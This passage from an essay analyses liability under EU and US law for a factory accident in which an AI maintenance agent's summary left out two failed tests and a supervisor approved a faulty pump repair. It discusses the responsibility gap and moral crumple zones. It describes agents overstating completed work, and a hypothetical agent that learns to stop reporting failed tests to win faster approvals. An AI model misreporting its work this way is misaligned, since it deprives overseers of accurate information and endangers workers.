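- **Old products.** It applies to products that reached the market or entered service after 8 December 2026, a date fixed by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, though Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules.
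- **Business losses.** Only people can claim. The technician can seek compensation for the burn, but the factory cannot use the directive to recover the price of a ruined pump or its wafers.
- **Services.** The directive does not generally cover services, so a contractor that repairs a pump without substantially modifying it is not liable as a manufacturer.

Because services are excluded, the law oddly treats the same mistake differently depending on whether a person or a robot makes it. A technician injured because a contractor's employee left a bolt loose normally has to prove carelessness, but if a defective robot left it loose, the robot's maker may be strictly liable. The contractor's liability for failing to check the robot would still depend on carelessness under national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025,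 according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 of the 27 had reported no significant progress. If a country misses the deadline, the technician generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

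### The European employer and supervisor

The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect workers who use machines. Most of these rules follow EU directives on workplace safety. Under the 1989 Framework Directive, an employer must ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Hiring an outside safety service does not remove this duty, and neither do the workers' own obligations. The 2009 directive on work equipment requires competent people to inspect equipment after events that could make it unsafe, such as modifications, and to record the results.

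The factory owner therefore has the broadest safety duty in the case. It cannot answer the technician's complaint merely by showing that a contractor maintained the robot or a supervisor pressed the button. However, many European countries compensate workplace injuries through insurance and restrict lawsuits against the employer, so this duty does not always lead to a large damages claim.

Workers must take reasonable care of themselves and others, in line with their training and instructions. A supervisor who ignored a clearly displayed failed test could face discipline, and in some countries prosecution for causing an injury through negligence. Here, the display hid the failures, which makes it much harder to prove that the supervisor was careless.

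The next table shows which EU rules reach a maintenance system like this one.

| Rule | Likely to reach | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | New maintenance robots and repair cells | An agent that only diagnoses faults and drafts work orders |
| Its supervisory function | A new autonomous inspection robot that moves around the plant | A fixed repair arm; approval of another machine's repair |
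| Requirements reflecting Article 14, by 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in machinery, such as a self-learning safety camera | An ordinary maintenance agent |
| Article 26, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses | An agent that assigns work by judging technicians' behaviour | High-risk AI in machinery |
| Product Liability Directive | Robots, agents and finished systems sold after 8 December 2026 | Repair services; the factory's own losses |
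| National workplace safety law | The factory owner, whatever technology it uses | Suppliers that employ nobody at the site, in most cases |

### The same accident in the United States

No general US law requires manufacturers to certify factory machines before sale, as the Machinery Regulation does. US safety law places duties mainly on employers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, they must comply with OSHA's standards and keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The lockout duties described earlier would be central if the pump had started during the repair, but it failed in normal production.

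OSHA would therefore probably consider whether the company had breached its general duty. It would have to show, among other things, that the company or its industry recognised the danger and that a feasible precaution existed. Records of robots previously leaving bolts loose would help to show that the danger was recognised. OSHA can also cite a contractor that created or failed to correct a hazard, even if the injured person works for another company. The act requires employees to follow safety rules, but OSHA can fine only employers. In 2025, the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, about the cost of half an hour of downtime at GE Appliances' highest estimate.

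The act's criminal penalty for a safety violation applies only when a wilful breach of a standard causes an employee's death, as in the Ajin case, so it would not cover a nonfatal burn.

The technician would recover money mainly through workers' compensation and lawsuits against companies other than the employer. Workers' compensation pays medical bills and part of lost wages without proof of fault, and in return employees usually cannot sue their employer. If the factory employs the technician, the technician could still sue the robot's maker, the agent's supplier, the integrator or the contractor.

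Product liability is mostly state law. It generally covers manufacturing defects, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings, but the tests vary by state. The torque sensor is plainly part of a product, while the law is less settled on whether stand-alone software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but that early ruling did not decide that every AI service is a product. If a court treated the maintenance agent as a service, the technician would probably have to prove that the agent's supplier was negligent.

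American courts may also treat the supervisor's approval differently. In some states, a jury divides fault among everyone involved, including an employer that the technician cannot sue, and each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose the damages are $1 million. If the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the employer, the technician can collect $700,000 from the suppliers. If the suppliers persuade the jury that the supervisor's approval makes the employer 70% responsible, they pay only $300,000. This gives them a strong financial reason to present the approval as the main cause.

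The EU directive gives manufacturers less reason to blame the supervisor. A manufacturer of a defective product cannot reduce what it owes an injured technician because someone else, such as the supervisor, also contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that party afterwards. It can still argue that its product had no defect or that the supervisor's approval alone caused the injury.

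### Contracts and insurance

Although a contract between the companies cannot take away the technician's rights under the EU directive, it can decide which of them finally bears the cost. For example, it might require the integrator to repay the factory for any damages caused by missing information on the approval screen. If the contract limits that repayment to the integrator's €50,000 fee, it covers only one-sixteenth of an €800,000 claim.

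The more useful clauses assign work before an accident. Matheson advises life-science companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides on corrective action. The advice fits maintenance well. For the pump, the contract could make the contractor responsible for the weekly torque check, the agent's supplier for announcing each model change, and the factory for stopping the robot if either fails to do so. It should also give the factory access to the agent's logs, because a supplier in a dispute has little reason to volunteer them.

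Insurance may not divide responsibility the same way. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These could exclude a maintenance agent built on a language model even if the robot beside it is insured as an ordinary machine. A factory should establish whether its policy covers the agent before letting it release machines, because after a loss the insurer may blame the agent's summary while the software supplier blames the bolts.

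### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility for some actions of machines that learn in use. He reasoned that people can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person has enough knowledge and control of it. A machine that learns in use can change the rules by which it acts, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

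In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the technology ethicist Deborah Johnson disputes that automation will inevitably leave no one responsible. She argues that responsibility depends on the arrangements people make as they develop a technology, not just on how it works. People can assign duties before anyone uses the machine. A supplier that cannot predict a particular output may still be responsible for testing, setting limits, warning users and withdrawing the product when it fails.

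Most of the pump case supports Johnson. Sensors drift, and the contractor had a duty to check for this. The agent's exact summary may have been unpredictable, but this kind of error was predictable because agents in published tests had already overstated what they had completed. The integrator could have displayed the test results without predicting what the agent would write.

Matthias's argument is stronger in a slightly different case, where the agent learns from approvals over several months. Supervisors respond faster when a summary lists no failed tests, so the agent gradually stops reporting them. Nobody intended or noticed this, but someone decided to let the agent keep learning on live repairs and to reward it for quick approvals. That person may deserve blame for a reckless decision, but it would be unfair to blame them as though they had hidden the test results themselves.

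The technician can receive compensation under strict liability in either version, because strict liability does not depend on blame. This answers much of Matthias's concern about legal liability but leaves the moral question open. However, an EU manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, unless national law removes this defence. An unforeseeable result of learning might qualify, but the defence would be difficult to use for a failure that researchers had already described.

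Assigning duties in advance makes it clear whom to blame for a failed repair, but it does not protect anyone if the person assigned has no means of carrying out the duty. For example, a factory can write "the supervisor is responsible for checking all repairs" without giving the supervisor any way to check them.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger that the nearest human operator will be blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

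A later outcome partly fits her description. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber, for its weak safety culture and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company. The operator, who was not blameless, was the only party to face a criminal charge. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

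The supervisor in the pump case is in a similar position and had less opportunity to prevent the harm. The supervisor gave the approval, but the decision to hide the test results was made in a design meeting a year earlier. Government guidance that people remain responsible for functional safety does not identify which people, and an organisation could easily take it to mean whoever gave the final approval.

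Elish's idea should not excuse every operator. If the screen had shown two failed tests in red and the supervisor approved the repair anyway, much of the blame would be fair. To check whether blame is fair, the plant can give the same request, with the same screen and time limit, to other qualified supervisors. If nine out of ten approve it, replacing the first supervisor will not prevent another accident, but if nine out of ten refuse, the first supervisor's conduct needs explaining. The plant should mix the request with ordinary ones and not reveal which repair failed, because people judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly.

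### What the decision record should contain

A good decision record would settle many of the factual disputes. The table uses the pump as an example.

| Part of the record | Entry for the pump | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Raw vibration from all three tests, and the torque and angle for each bolt | Whether evidence of a fault was available |
| Model version | Versions of the agent, its instructions and the robot's program, with the date of the last change | Whether the behaviour followed an update |
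| Proposal | The agent's exact text and a copy of the approval screen | Whether the supervisor could see the failed tests |
| Check results | Every check that passed, failed or did not run, and the date of the last test-rig check | Whether the contractor had skipped its work |
| Approver | Name, role, training and authority to refuse | Whether the factory had chosen a suitable person |
| Time allowed | Four minutes allowed, 50 seconds used, 31st request of the night | Whether a proper review was possible |
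| Changes made | Parts fitted, settings altered, and who or what altered them | What was different when the pump restarted |
| Restart test | Every attempt, the limits used and who set them | Whether repeated testing hid a fault |

The agent should not be able to edit this record, and all entries should use the same clock. Otherwise the agent's supplier could argue that the summary arrived after the approval, or the factory could argue that the two failed tests belonged to another pump.

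The EU Machinery Regulation requires much narrower logs. A machine must be able to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also be able to record the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. Both logs exist solely to show authorities that the machine complies. They would probably omit the torque readings and the supervisor's screen, and the regulation does not specify whether a court could order the logs' disclosure in the technician's claim.

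The retention periods are also too short for a dispute. Under the EU directive, an injured person generally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The outer limit is ten years, or 25 for some injuries that are slow to appear. A claim made two years after the accident could therefore come too late to use data kept for only one year.

Keeping the important data for ten years need not cost much. At 10,000 readings a second and two bytes per reading, an hour of raw vibration data takes up 72 megabytes. A factory that keeps one hour from each of 1,000 repairs a year would add 72 gigabytes annually, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The record contains information about employees, so European privacy law limits who may use it and for what. Supervisors may reasonably object if managers rank them by response times collected for accident investigations.

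### What the record cannot prove

A record can accurately log false measurements, such as the torque readings from the robot's faulty sensor. The agent's written explanation is also limited evidence of why it left out the failed tests, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with what caused its output.

The record alone cannot show whether the supervisor had a real chance to object. It may show that four minutes were available and that the screen had a "refuse" button, but not whether the supervisor understood the summary, was exhausted, or had watched a colleague lose a bonus for delaying production. Investigators would need to interview staff and check how many requests were waiting and how managers had treated earlier refusals.

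A log also gives the most detail about the last person to act. It includes the supervisor's name and the time of the click to the second, but usually nothing about the engineer who removed the test results from the screen or the manager who put one person in charge of the whole night's requests. A factory that wants a fair account of a failed repair should record those decisions in the same file, with names, dates and reasons.
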